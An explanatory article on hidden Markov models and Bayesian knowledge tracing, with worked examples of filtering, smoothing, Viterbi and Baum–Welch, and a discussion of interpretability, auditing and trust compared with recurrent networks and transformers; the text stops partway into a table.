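# Hidden Markov models and neural sequence models: readable hidden states, statistical guarantees and predictive accuracy

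## How a hidden Markov model works and how its state differs from a neural network's

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a probability model for sequences. At each step, the process that produces the sequence is in one of a small number of hidden states, which nobody observes directly. The process moves between states with fixed probabilities, and the observed output at each step depends only on the state at that step. Engineers have used HMMs to transcribe recorded speech, and biologists have used them to find genes in DNA. In uses like these, a hidden state often corresponds to something specialists already have a name for, such as a part of speech or a coding stretch of a chromosome.

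Neural sequence models, such as recurrent networks and transformers (the design behind today's large language models), also use information from earlier items in a sequence to predict later ones. They store this information in vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which training does not label. Someone who has to check a model before trusting it therefore has a reason to prefer the HMM, while someone who only wants the best forecast may have a reason to prefer the network. The strength of each reason depends heavily on what a "state" is in each kind of model.

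Leonard Baum and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton developed the HMM in papers published in 1966 and 1967. They built on the chains that A. A. Markov had used in 1913 to predict vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Researchers began using HMMs for speech recognition in the mid-1970s and for analyzing biological sequences in the late 1980s.

### The parts of the model

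An HMM has K hidden states. An initial distribution π gives the probability of starting in each state. A K × K transition matrix gives the probabilities of moving between states. Its entry in row i and column j, a(i, j), is the probability of moving from state i to state j in one step, so each row sums to 1. Each state j also has an emission distribution b(o | j), which gives the probability of each possible observation o while the process is in state j.

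Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Hidden Markov Models*, illustrate these parts with a puzzle by the computer scientist Jason Eisner. A climatologist in the year 2799 has no weather records for Baltimore in the summer of 2020, only a diary of how many ice creams one man ate each day. The hidden state is each day's weather, hot or cold, and the observation is the number of ice creams he ate, 1, 2 or 3. The first day is hot with probability 0.8. After a hot day, the next day is hot with probability 0.6 and cold with probability 0.4. On a hot day the man eats three ice creams with probability 0.4 and one with probability 0.2. On a cold day he eats three with probability 0.1.

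These numbers fix the probability of any weather sequence together with any diary. In general, for states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on and observations o₁, o₂, o₃ and so on, the joint probability is

P(states, observations) = π(s₁) b(o₁ | s₁) × a(s₁, s₂) b(o₂ | s₂) × a(s₂, s₃) b(o₃ | s₃) × …

with one pair of factors for each step. For the weather hot, hot, cold and the diary 3, 1, 3 the product is (0.8 × 0.4) × (0.6 × 0.2) × (0.4 × 0.1), or about 0.0015.

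Three assumptions make the product this simple. The Markov property means that the next state depends only on the present state. Output independence means that each observation depends only on the state at that moment, so yesterday's ice creams have no bearing on today's once the weather is known. The third assumption is that the probabilities a and b stay the same at every step. Jurafsky and Martin name the first two, but the third appears only in the notation, where a and b have no time index.

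### A student who has or has not mastered a skill

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) is an HMM with just two hidden states: a student has mastered a skill, or has not. The observations are right and wrong answers to questions that call for the skill. Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced it in the mid-1990s for tutoring software at Carnegie Mellon University, and the tutor runs one such model for each skill. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, define its four parameters, to which the example here gives the following values:

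- initial mastery, 0.4: the probability that the student has the skill before the first question;
- learning, 0.15: the probability of moving from "not mastered" to "mastered" at each question;
- guess, 0.2: the probability of a right answer without the skill;
- slip, 0.1: the probability of a wrong answer despite having it.

An unrestricted HMM with two states and two possible observations needs five numbers. BKT needs four because it sets the fifth, the probability of forgetting a mastered skill, to zero.

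Each general assumption implies something about students. Under the Markov property, it makes no difference how long ago a student learned the skill. Under output independence, a slip on one question makes a slip on the next no more likely, so the model does not allow for tiredness or distraction causing several slips in a row. A student who lacks the skill is as likely to learn it from the tenth question as from the first. The student is also as likely to learn it from a wrong answer as from a correct guess, because the transition probabilities of an HMM depend on the present state and not on the observation.

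After the student answers a question, the probability of mastery is updated in two stages. Bayes' rule first revises it by comparing how often students with and without the skill would give that answer. The learning step then accounts for the chance that a student who lacked the skill picked it up from this question.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mastered, and answers this way | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
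| Not mastered, and answers this way | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| Probability of this answer | 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48 | 0.04 + 0.48 = 0.52 |
| Probability of mastery, given the answer | 0.36 ÷ 0.48 = 0.75 | 0.04 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.08 |
| After the learning step | 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 0.79 | 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.15 ≈ 0.22 |
| Probability that the next answer is right | 0.79 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.2 ≈ 0.75 | 0.22 × 0.9 + 0.78 × 0.2 ≈ 0.35 |

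The belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the observations so far. With two states, the probability of "mastered" is enough to specify it, because the two probabilities sum to 1. The last row of the table shows how to turn the belief into a forecast by weighting the answer expected in each state by the probability that the student is in that state. The belief and the forecast are different quantities, even when their values are close.

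In BKT the state can only go from "not mastered" to "mastered", but the belief about that state can go down as well as up. When an error lowers the belief from 0.4 to 0.08, it is evidence that the student never had the skill, not that the student forgot it. With the parameters above, two errors in a row lower a belief of 0.95 to 0.38. *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* (Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer, 2016) says that once BKT has inferred mastery, even a long run of poor answers cannot alter the inferred state, but strictly that holds only for a belief of exactly 1.

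The belief has a floor. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (van de Sande, 2013) shows that if the student gets every question wrong, the belief settles at (1 − guess) × learning ÷ (1 − guess − slip), which here is 0.8 × 0.15 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.17. At that level, the 15 per cent chance of having learned from each further question raises the belief by exactly as much as another wrong answer lowers it. The paper also shows that guess and slip must add up to less than 1 for the update to behave sensibly. If they add up to more than 1, right answers lower the belief in mastery and wrong answers raise it.

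The Carnegie Mellon tutors use the belief to decide what the student does next. A bar on the screen shows it for each skill, and the student keeps getting problems until the probability of mastery reaches 0.95 for every skill in the section. With the parameters above, answering the first two questions correctly raises the belief to 0.952. A student who gets the first question wrong needs three right answers after it to reach the threshold.

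### Filtering, smoothing and the most likely path

Suppose the student gets the first question wrong and the next two right. Because the student never forgets the skill once learned, only four histories are possible, and the joint probability of each history and the three answers is a product of a few probabilities.

| History | Product | Joint probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered from the start | (0.4 × 0.1) × (1 × 0.9) × (1 × 0.9) | 0.0324 | 28% |
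| Learned after question 1 | (0.6 × 0.8) × (0.15 × 0.9) × (1 × 0.9) | 0.0583 | 50% |
| Learned after question 2 | (0.6 × 0.8) × (0.85 × 0.2) × (0.15 × 0.9) | 0.0110 | 10% |
| Not mastered at question 3 | (0.6 × 0.8) × (0.85 × 0.2) × (0.85 × 0.2) | 0.0139 | 12% |

We can use this table to answer three questions about the student. The first is whether the student has the skill now, at question 3. The top three histories all end in mastery, and their probabilities add up to 88 per cent, so the student probably has it. Computing the present state from the observations so far is called filtering, and the result is called the belief state.

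The model can also use all the answers to estimate whether the student already had the skill at question 1. Only the top history has the skill present then, so the probability is 0.28, up from 0.08 straight after the wrong answer. The two right answers that followed make it more plausible that the error was a slip. Revising the estimate of an earlier state in light of later observations is called smoothing. A tutor choosing the next problem can use only filtering, since the later answers do not exist yet. A researcher studying last year's records has all the answers and can smooth.

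The remaining question is which complete history is most probable. Here it is "learned after question 1", which has a probability of about one half.

Listing every history is practical for three questions and two states, but if every transition is possible, a sequence of T steps with K states has K^T histories, which is over a billion for two states and 30 steps. The standard algorithms avoid the list by using the Markov property. All histories that are in state j at step t have the same probabilities for what follows, whatever their past, so the algorithms need to keep only one number for each state at each step.

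For filtering, the forward algorithm keeps αₜ(j), the total probability of the observations up to step t together with being in state j at that step. To get it, one takes each state i at the previous step, multiplies its α by the probability of moving from i to j, adds up the results over all i, and multiplies the sum by the probability of the new observation in state j:

αₜ(j) = [ αₜ₋₁(1) a(1, j) + … + αₜ₋₁(K) a(K, j) ] × b(oₜ | j)

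Dividing each αₜ(j) by the sum of αₜ over all states gives the belief state. For the student, α at question 1 is 0.04 for "mastered" and 0.48 for "not mastered". At question 2, α is (0.04 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.15) × 0.9 = 0.1008 for "mastered" and (0.48 × 0.85) × 0.2 = 0.0816 for "not mastered", so the belief in mastery is 0.1008 ÷ 0.1824, or 0.55. The work grows as K² × T, so it takes about 120 multiplications in the case where the list would have had a billion rows. Adding up the α values at the last step also gives the total probability of the whole sequence, which people use to compare how well different HMMs fit the same data.

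Smoothing needs a second pass, from the end of the sequence to the beginning. At each step, this pass computes the probability of all the later observations given each possible state. A student who has the skill at question 1 answers the next two questions correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while a student who lacks it does so with probability of about 0.17. Multiplying these probabilities by their forward values, 0.04 and 0.48, and dividing the first product by the sum of both gives the 0.28 in the table.

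The Viterbi algorithm finds the most likely path through the hidden states. It is the forward algorithm with the sum replaced by a maximum. At each step, it keeps only the most likely history leading to each state, along with a pointer to the previous state in that history. After the last step, it picks the state with the highest value and follows the pointers back to recover the path.

The most likely path and the belief state can disagree, as they do in the example. After a wrong answer and then a right one, the belief in mastery at question 2 is 0.55, so the student is more likely than not to have mastered the skill by then. Yet the single most probable history, at 45 per cent, is that the student still lacks the skill and guessed. Mastery is more likely overall because two histories lead to it: "learned after question 1", at 36 per cent, and "mastered from the start", at 20 per cent.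 When the third answer is also right, the most likely path changes to "learned after question 1". Anyone who reads states off an HMM should know which of the two computations produced them.

All three computations start from given parameter values. The Baum–Welch algorithm, the standard way to estimate those values from data, uses smoothed probabilities in each iteration.

### How recurrent networks and transformers carry the past

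Filtering is a recurrence. The new belief comes from the old belief and the new observation, and once it has been computed the older observations can be thrown away. A recurrent neural network has the same outline. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, write its basic form as

hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ)

where xₜ is a vector that encodes the current input, hₜ is the network's internal vector, U and W are matrices of learned weights, and g is a simple function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. A third matrix, V, turns hₜ into a prediction. Training consists of adjusting the three matrices, a little at a time, so that the predictions come closer to what happens next in the data. The people who design the network choose how many numbers hₜ has. They do not choose what any of the numbers stands for.

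Most of these networks have been long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a more elaborate type introduced by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Each unit in an LSTM has a memory cell and a set of gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. One gate multiplies the old content of the cell, another multiplies the new content before adding it, and a third controls how much of the result the rest of the network receives. If the first gate stays near 1 and the second near 0, the cell holds its value over many steps. Khajah and colleagues point out that this closely resembles the mastery state in BKT, which also stays on once it has switched on.

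Deep knowledge tracing (DKT), which Chris Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces BKT with such a network. *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021) describes the input at each step as a vector of zeros and ones that encodes which skill the question required and whether the student answered correctly. The network outputs, for each skill, the probability that the student would answer a question on that skill correctly. A single network handles all skills and receives the student's answers in their original order, whereas BKT first sorts them by skill.

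A transformer stores vectors for all the earlier items instead of keeping a running summary of this kind, and it combines them anew at every step through an operation called attention. The network computes a "query" from the vector of the current item, and a "key" and a "value" from the vector of each item so far, each through a learned matrix. Each item's score is the dot product of its key with the query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. In a transformer for student answers, when the current item is a question on fractions, most of the weight might fall on the last few fractions questions and very little on the geometry questions in between. Real transformers run many such operations in parallel and stack them in layers with small feed-forward networks in between. They also need to encode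 each item's position, since a weighted average by itself does not depend on order.

A transformer's stored past therefore grows with the sequence, up to the limit its designers set, whereas an HMM's belief state always has K numbers, however long the sequence is.

### Why one number in the vector need not have a meaning

A belief state is a vector too. What sets it apart is that the model's definition fixes the role of every entry. Entry j is the probability of state j, it goes with row j of the transition matrix and with the emission distribution of state j, and a person can look at both to find out what kind of condition state j is. (Whether the name that the person then gives it is the right one is a separate matter.)

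Nothing comparable holds for hₜ. Imagine a network that tracks two skills, fractions and decimals, as 1 for mastered and 0 for not. It could store fractions in the first coordinate and decimals in the second, or it could store their sum in the first and fractions minus decimals in the second. The predictions would be the same either way, because the part of the network that makes them can add the two coordinates and halve the result to recover fractions, and subtract the second from the first and halve the result to recover decimals. But under the second scheme, a person who sees a 1 in the first coordinate learns only that the student has one of the two skills, and needs the second coordinate to tell which.

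Training doesn't favour giving each concept its own coordinate over spreading concepts across several, because the objective measures only prediction and both arrangements predict equally well. In a transformer, the coordinates of the vectors passed between layers can be mixed almost freely, because the matrices that read and write those vectors can absorb the change. A recurrent network allows less mixing because the function g acts on each coordinate separately, but its training objective also has no term that ties a coordinate to a concept. A network may also represent more features than it has coordinates by giving each feature its own direction in the space, in which case features must share coordinates.

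Some individual coordinates of a neural network's state do have a meaning. Andrej Karpathy, Justin Johnson and Li Fei-Fei showed in 2015 that, in networks that predict text one character at a time, some single cells keep track of whether the text is inside quotation marks or brackets. Khajah and colleagues later called the interpretation of individual weights and units "pretty much impossible", which is too strong. But researchers have to look for cells with a readable meaning in each trained network, whereas an HMM fixes which state each entry stands for before any data arrive.

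Writers on knowledge tracing disagree about how interpretable DKT is. *Improving Deep Knowledge Tracing via Gated Architectures and Adaptive Optimization* (2025) describes LSTMs as an interpretable way to follow a student's progress. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) criticizes DKT because its hidden vector gives no explicit level of mastery. The survey's argument is stronger. The readable part of DKT is its output, the probability of a correct answer on each skill, which corresponds to the bottom row of the BKT table above. DKT has no counterpart to the rows that separate mastery from guessing and slipping.

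DKT also has far more parameters than BKT. For 50 skills, BKT has 50 × 4 = 200 parameters, and each is a probability with a plain description, such as the chance of guessing right on single-digit addition. Khajah and colleagues put DKT for the same 50 skills, with 200 LSTM units, at roughly 250,000. If the input vector has 100 entries, one for each skill answered correctly and one for each answered incorrectly, then every unit needs four sets of 301 weights (100 from the inputs, 200 from the units and a constant), which makes 240,800 for the 200 units. The output layer adds 50 × 201 = 10,050, for a total of 250,850. One restricted setting of these weights would make the network behave much like BKT. Other settings can capture patterns that BKT cannot express, such as practice in one skill that helps with another.

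## The argument that readable states make a model easier to audit and trust

A teacher could read through the 200 parameters that BKT needs for 50 skills in an afternoon. The case for preferring a model like that, when decisions about people depend on it, runs as follows:

1. People who use a model for high-stakes decisions must be able to find its errors.
2. If the parts of the model have meanings, a specialist can compare them with what the field already knows, and some of the errors will show.
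3. If the model is opaque, someone has to add an explanation afterwards, and that explanation may misdescribe what the model does.
4. So the readable model is the better choice, unless it costs too much accuracy.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes an error that would not be visible in accuracy figures. A model trained on medical records predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Those patients had in fact died less often because they had received more aggressive treatment, so testing the model on similar records would have confirmed the pattern. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given asthma patients low priority. A doctor who could see that the model linked asthma to a lower risk of death would object at once.

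### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes this argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She notes that an explanation in machine learning is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation always matched the original, nobody would need the original, so it must differ somewhere, and the person relying on it usually doesn't know where. In Rudin's hypothetical example, an explanation that agrees with the model on 90 per cent of cases is wrong about the other 10 per cent. Even an imitation with nearly identical outputs may use different inputs to produce them.

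Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin answers that race correlates with age and criminal record in these data, so the approximation could use race even if COMPAS does not. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules has error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

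The COMPAS example is weaker evidence against neural networks than it seems, because COMPAS is opaque for a different reason. Its owner keeps the formula secret, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if published, whereas a neural network stays opaque even when all its weights are public.

For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin considers a rule against deploying a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. Both proposals assume that these alternatives are often nearly as accurate. Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that there is "no scientific evidence" for one when the full process of turning data into knowledge is considered. In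 a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, changing the algorithm on a fixed dataset made a difference of at most 1 per cent. Interpreting the results and then correcting the data and the assumptions behind them brought significant gains.

The claim has limits that matter for HMMs. Rudin and colleagues grant that neural networks have the advantage on raw data such as sound and text, where a single item means little by itself. They also grant that accuracy nearly always suffers when a model has to be very small, and an HMM is readable largely because it has few states. The large comparisons mostly use tables with one row per case, not sequences. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 such tables and found no stable ranking of the methods for classification, but it did not test opaque models or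 sequences.

In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) measure the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. They fix how much complexity a reader will accept, look for the most accurate model within that limit, and repeat this for other limits. The resulting curve shows how much accuracy is lost by keeping models interpretable, for one dataset and one class of models. For an HMM, the natural limit is the number of states. Later sections compare the accuracy of HMMs and neural networks on student answers, simulated sequences and animal choices.

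### The kind of transparency an HMM has

"Interpretable" can refer to several properties, and an HMM has some of them more clearly than others. Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which draws useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. Supporting a diagnosis with similar past cases is an example of post-hoc explanation.

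Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand its training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that the procedure will reach a unique solution.

BKT is simulatable, since each update takes a handful of multiplications, and it is decomposable. Its training is less transparent, because the Baum–Welch algorithm can end at different parameters depending on its starting values. A large HMM is not simulatable. With 50 states it has 50 × 49 = 2,450 free transition probabilities, which nobody can keep in mind at once, although each still has a plain description. Lipton similarly argues that a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a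 compact neural network.

Lipton also warns that a readable part of a model can mislead when read alone. In a linear model, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes age. Similarly, the state labelled "mastered" in a two-state HMM may split in two when the modeller adds a third state, and each half will have its own slip probability. A state's meaning therefore depends partly on which other states the model includes.

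### What an auditor can check

An auditor would naturally start with the emission distributions, because a specialist often has independent knowledge of what they should be. In BKT, the guess and slip probabilities define them. The guess probability of 0.2 in the worked example is what pure chance gives on a multiple-choice question with five options. If the fitted value for a skill tested only by such questions were 0.45, the auditor would want to know what else was helping students who supposedly lacked the skill. The wrong options might be easy to rule out, or the hints might give too much away.

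The transition matrix gives the expected time spent in each state. If state i continues to the next step with probability a(i, i), its expected duration is 1 ÷ (1 − a(i, i)) steps. A student without the skill fails to learn it from an exercise with probability 0.85, so the expected stay in "not mastered" is 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7 exercises. A teacher with experience teaching the skill can judge whether that is plausible.

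The teacher can also check how the number of exercises needed to learn the skill varies between students. Because the chance of learning is fixed at 15 per cent per exercise, the model predicts that 15 per cent of the students who begin without the skill will learn it from the first exercise, and that about 20 per cent (0.85¹⁰) will still lack it after ten. If hardly anyone in a real classroom learns the skill before the third exercise, the model is wrong about how students learn, even if it predicts the average number of exercises correctly.

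The modeller can rule out impossible transitions in an HMM by setting their probabilities to zero. BKT does this with forgetting, and a model of an incurable disease could do it with recovery. The Baum–Welch algorithm keeps these probabilities at zero, so the constraint survives fitting. An LSTM has no weight for "recovery" that the modeller could set to zero.

An auditor can also trace how a single prediction was calculated. After a first wrong answer, the example student has a 0.35 chance of answering the next question correctly. That figure depends on a 0.22 probability of mastery, which was updated from the initial 0.4. Someone who thinks the slip probability should be 0.2 instead of 0.1 can redo the calculation and find that the probability of mastery rises from 0.22 to 0.27. The disagreement is then about one number, and anyone can calculate the effect of changing it.

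The last check is whether the model fits a student's record. The forward algorithm gives the total probability of any sequence, and if a record is much less probable than others of the same length, the model describes that student poorly. The lengths must match because every further answer lowers the probability. Suppose one student gets five questions wrong and then five right, while another gets five right and then five wrong. With the parameters of the worked example, the first record has a probability of about 0.013 and the second about 0.000017, some 730 times less. The second student may have forgotten the skill, grown tired, or let someone else answer, and BKT allows for none of these. An auditor can run the same check on DKT by multiplying the probabilities it gave to the answers that occurred. The HMM's advantage is that the auditor can then look to its stated assumptions for possible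 explanations of the poor fit.

### A fault that shows in two parameters

This kind of reading catches a fault that knowledge tracing researchers have long known about. A fitted BKT model sometimes gives a guess or slip probability above 0.5. A slip above 0.5 means that students who have "mastered" the skill get most questions wrong, and a guess above 0.5 means that students who lack it get most questions right. Researchers call a model degenerate when its parameters contradict the idea that knowing a skill leads to better answers.

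Baker, Corbett and Aleven (2008), in *More Accurate Student Modeling through Contextual Estimation of Slip and Guess Probabilities*, addressed the problem by estimating the probabilities of guessing and slipping from the context of each answer. According to the teaching materials *KT Learning Lab 1*, they also proposed that both probabilities should stay below 0.5, whereas Joe Beck asked only that the two add up to less than 1.

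Beck's rule marks the point where the meaning of "mastered" actually reverses, as van de Sande also found. With a guess probability of 0.6 and a slip probability of 0.1, a right answer still raises the estimated probability of mastery from 0.4 to 0.5, so "mastered" keeps its meaning even though the guess probability breaks the stricter rule. On true-or-false questions, chance alone gives a guess probability of 0.5, so the stricter rule would reject a valid fit.

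When guess and slip sum to more than 1, the tutor's decisions are reversed. Suppose the fit gives a guess of 0.9 and a slip of 0.8, with initial mastery and learning as before. A right answer now lowers the belief in mastery from 0.4 to 0.13, and the learning step raises it only to 0.26. A student who answers everything correctly settles at a belief of about 0.19 and never reaches the 0.95 threshold that ends practice. A student who gets the first two questions wrong reaches 0.98, and the tutor moves on to the next skill.

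Fitting can miss the true parameters even when the data come from an ordinary BKT model. Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, simulated 100 datasets from known parameters, each with 300 students answering ten questions. They ran the Baum–Welch algorithm on each dataset from random starting values. The estimates were close to the true parameters in 80 cases and far from them in 20. They then fitted a single dataset from 100 different starting points and got the same split, which suggests that the failures came from the starting values rather than the data.

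All 20 bad fits broke at least one of two constraints, and none of the 80 good fits broke either. The first constraint is that guess and slip add up to no more than 1. The second is that initial mastery is above the level that the belief in mastery approaches after endless wrong answers, because below that level a wrong answer would raise the belief. A modified fitting procedure that enforces both constraints came close to the true parameters every time.

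With real students, a violation may also point to a bad question. Shchepakin and colleagues suggest that some wording may lead skilled students to overthink and do worse than students who guess. The modified procedure would hide the violation, so there is reason to run the ordinary fit first and check its results.

An auditor could look for the same fault in DKT by feeding it sequences of answers and checking whether a right answer lowers its predictions. That would test only the sequences the auditor tried, whereas in BKT the auditor can cover all sequences by checking a single sum. Neither inequality can show that students in the "mastered" state have learned what the teacher means by the skill, a problem that a later section discusses.

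### Auditing a model, trusting it and its being trustworthy

Experiments on whether people who are shown a readable model notice its mistakes have had discouraging results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model.

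In the first experiment, some participants saw a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Some saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw a black box. Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from the presentation.

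People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. To test whether people would catch a mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which both models overpriced. People who saw the coefficients corrected this price less than people who did not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

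Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people who saw the coefficients were worse at correcting the model because the extra information overloaded them, so they didn't notice that the apartment was unusual. In the third experiment, people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw the coefficients were no longer worse at correcting it. In the fourth, people saw the model first again, and the disadvantage returned, except among those who were also warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These results fit the explanation but don't rule out others.

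The participants were members of the public who used a regression model for a few minutes, and specialists with an HMM might do better. The researchers themselves audited the model successfully. They could see from the coefficients that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the odd apartments to test this. They say that this would have been harder with a black box. So the second premise holds up for someone looking for faults in a model, but much less well for someone using it to decide case after case, such as a teacher glancing at mastery bars. The experiments suggest asking the teacher for a judgment before showing the bar, or warning the teacher when a student's answers are unusual. An HMM's sequence probabilities could trigger such a warning.

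Rudin and colleagues say that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and that the decision may well be to distrust. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not rely on it more, and the difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

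Lipton asks what "trust" means. If it is confidence that a model performs well, measured accuracy should be enough to justify it. If it means being comfortable handing control to the model, it also matters which cases the model gets wrong, because errors that a person would have avoided are a reason to keep the person involved.

A model's trustworthiness depends on how it performs where people use it, not on how they feel about it or how easily they can read it. The BKT model with reversed parameters can be fully audited, and the audit shows that nobody should trust it. An opaque network that has performed well for years under the conditions of its use may deserve trust, even if nobody can justify that trust by looking inside it. But as the asthma example shows, a good record is weak evidence of how a model will perform when conditions change.

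### How reliable explanations of opaque models are

The third premise, that an explanation added afterwards may be unfaithful, can also be tested. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it on sequences of hospital data in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. They trained three neural networks (a recurrent one, a transformer and a hybrid of the two) to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They then applied six methods that score how much each diagnosis code or laboratory result contributed to a prediction.

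The researchers tested each explanation method by removing the inputs it had marked as important, which should change the prediction a lot, and then those it had marked as unimportant, which should change it little. They compared each method with a baseline that marked inputs at random.

| Method | How it scores an input | Times it lost to random marking |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up the output's response as the inputs move from a neutral baseline to their real values | 0 of 9 |
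| Chefer | Weights the network's attention by its effect on the output | 0 of 6 |
| SHAP | Averages the input's contribution over combinations of the other inputs | 0 of 9 |
| GIM | Uses gradients corrected for the way attention compensates for changes | 2 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | Passes differences from a baseline back through the layers | 3 of 9 |
| LIME | Fits a simple linear model around the one case | 3 of 9 |

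The Chefer method works only on networks with attention, so it has six comparisons instead of nine. It beat Integrated Gradients in four of them and ran about 15 times faster. SHAP was reliable but slow. The researchers estimate that explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality task would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME.

Rudin's warning is therefore right about some methods but too sweeping about others. LIME's explanations were worse than random marking in a third of the cases, while those from Integrated Gradients were better than chance in every case. Rudin concedes elsewhere in the paper that an added explanation can expose a serious fault. One network for reading X-rays had used the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment and not the patient, and Rudin thinks that even an explained black box would have revealed this.

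Even the successful methods reveal less than an HMM does. A high score indicates that the marked laboratory result affected the prediction, but does not show how the network used it. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog, where the map of the image regions that counted towards "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". In a BKT model, by contrast, we can trace the whole calculation from the answers to the belief, and from that belief to the forecast.

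### One model to predict and another to explain

Gervet, Schneider and colleagues, in *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?*, see "no compelling reason to use a single model for all purposes". They were responding to Carolyn Rosé and colleagues, who had argued in 2019 for giving more weight to interpretability and avoiding black boxes. Gervet and colleagues list three purposes for a model of student performance: guiding what the tutor does next, showing students an estimate of their own knowledge, and helping researchers and teachers improve the course. They say accuracy matters most for the first, and interpretable, stable parameters matter most for the last. They would accept a black box for guiding the tutor and use a separate model to help refine the account of which skills the course teaches.

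This is a good answer when the readable model is used to describe students in general. If BKT gives a skill a slip probability of 0.6, the course designers can look for badly worded questions on that skill and rewrite them, whichever model runs the tutor.

Using one model to decide and another to explain works poorly when someone challenges a particular decision. Suppose a network keeps a student on fractions for another week, and the school justifies this to the parents with BKT's estimate of the student's mastery. BKT did not make the decision, and might have made the opposite one for this student. Rudin objects to this kind of explanation. For the parents to get the real reason, either BKT has to make the decision or someone has to explain the network itself. The progress display is an intermediate case. Gervet and colleagues accept that it needs both accuracy and interpretability, and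 two separate models can supply both only if they agree.

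## How the parameters are estimated and what convergence is guaranteed

The parameters that an auditor reads in an HMM are estimates, so their reliability depends on the procedure that produced them. Simulations by Shchepakin and colleagues showed that the standard procedure can fail even on ideal data. Theoretical work explains how such failures happen and provides other procedures with stronger guarantees, but the one with the most direct guarantee for prediction does not return states that a person could name.

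### One iteration of the Baum–Welch algorithm

If the hidden states were visible, we could estimate the parameters by counting. The learning probability, for example, would be the number of times students moved from "not mastered" to "mastered", divided by the number of times they could have done so. The Baum–Welch algorithm replaces each count with its expected value under the current parameters. It then computes new parameters in the same way from the expected counts, and repeats both steps until the likelihood (the probability of the observed data under the model) hardly changes.

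The expected counts come from the two passes used for smoothing. The forward pass gives the values αₜ(i) as before. The backward pass gives βₜ(i), the probability of all later observations given state i at step t, starting from β = 1 at the last step:

βₜ(i) = a(i, 1) b(oₜ₊₁ | 1) βₜ₊₁(1) + … + a(i, K) b(oₜ₊₁ | K) βₜ₊₁(K)

If P is the total probability of the observations, the smoothed probability of state i at step t is

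γₜ(i) = αₜ(i) βₜ(i) ÷ P

and the probability of moving from state i to state j after step t is

ξₜ(i, j) = αₜ(i) a(i, j) b(oₜ₊₁ | j) βₜ₊₁(j) ÷ P

The new parameters are shares of these expected counts:

- new π(i) = γ₁(i);
- new a(i, j) = the sum of ξₜ(i, j) ÷ the sum of γₜ(i), both over steps 1 to T − 1;
- new b(o | i) = the sum of γₜ(i) over the steps where o occurred ÷ the sum of γₜ(i) over all steps.

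Take again the student who answers wrong, right, right, with the same parameters as before. The total probability of the three answers is 0.1156.

| | Question 1 (wrong) | Question 2 (right) | Question 3 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
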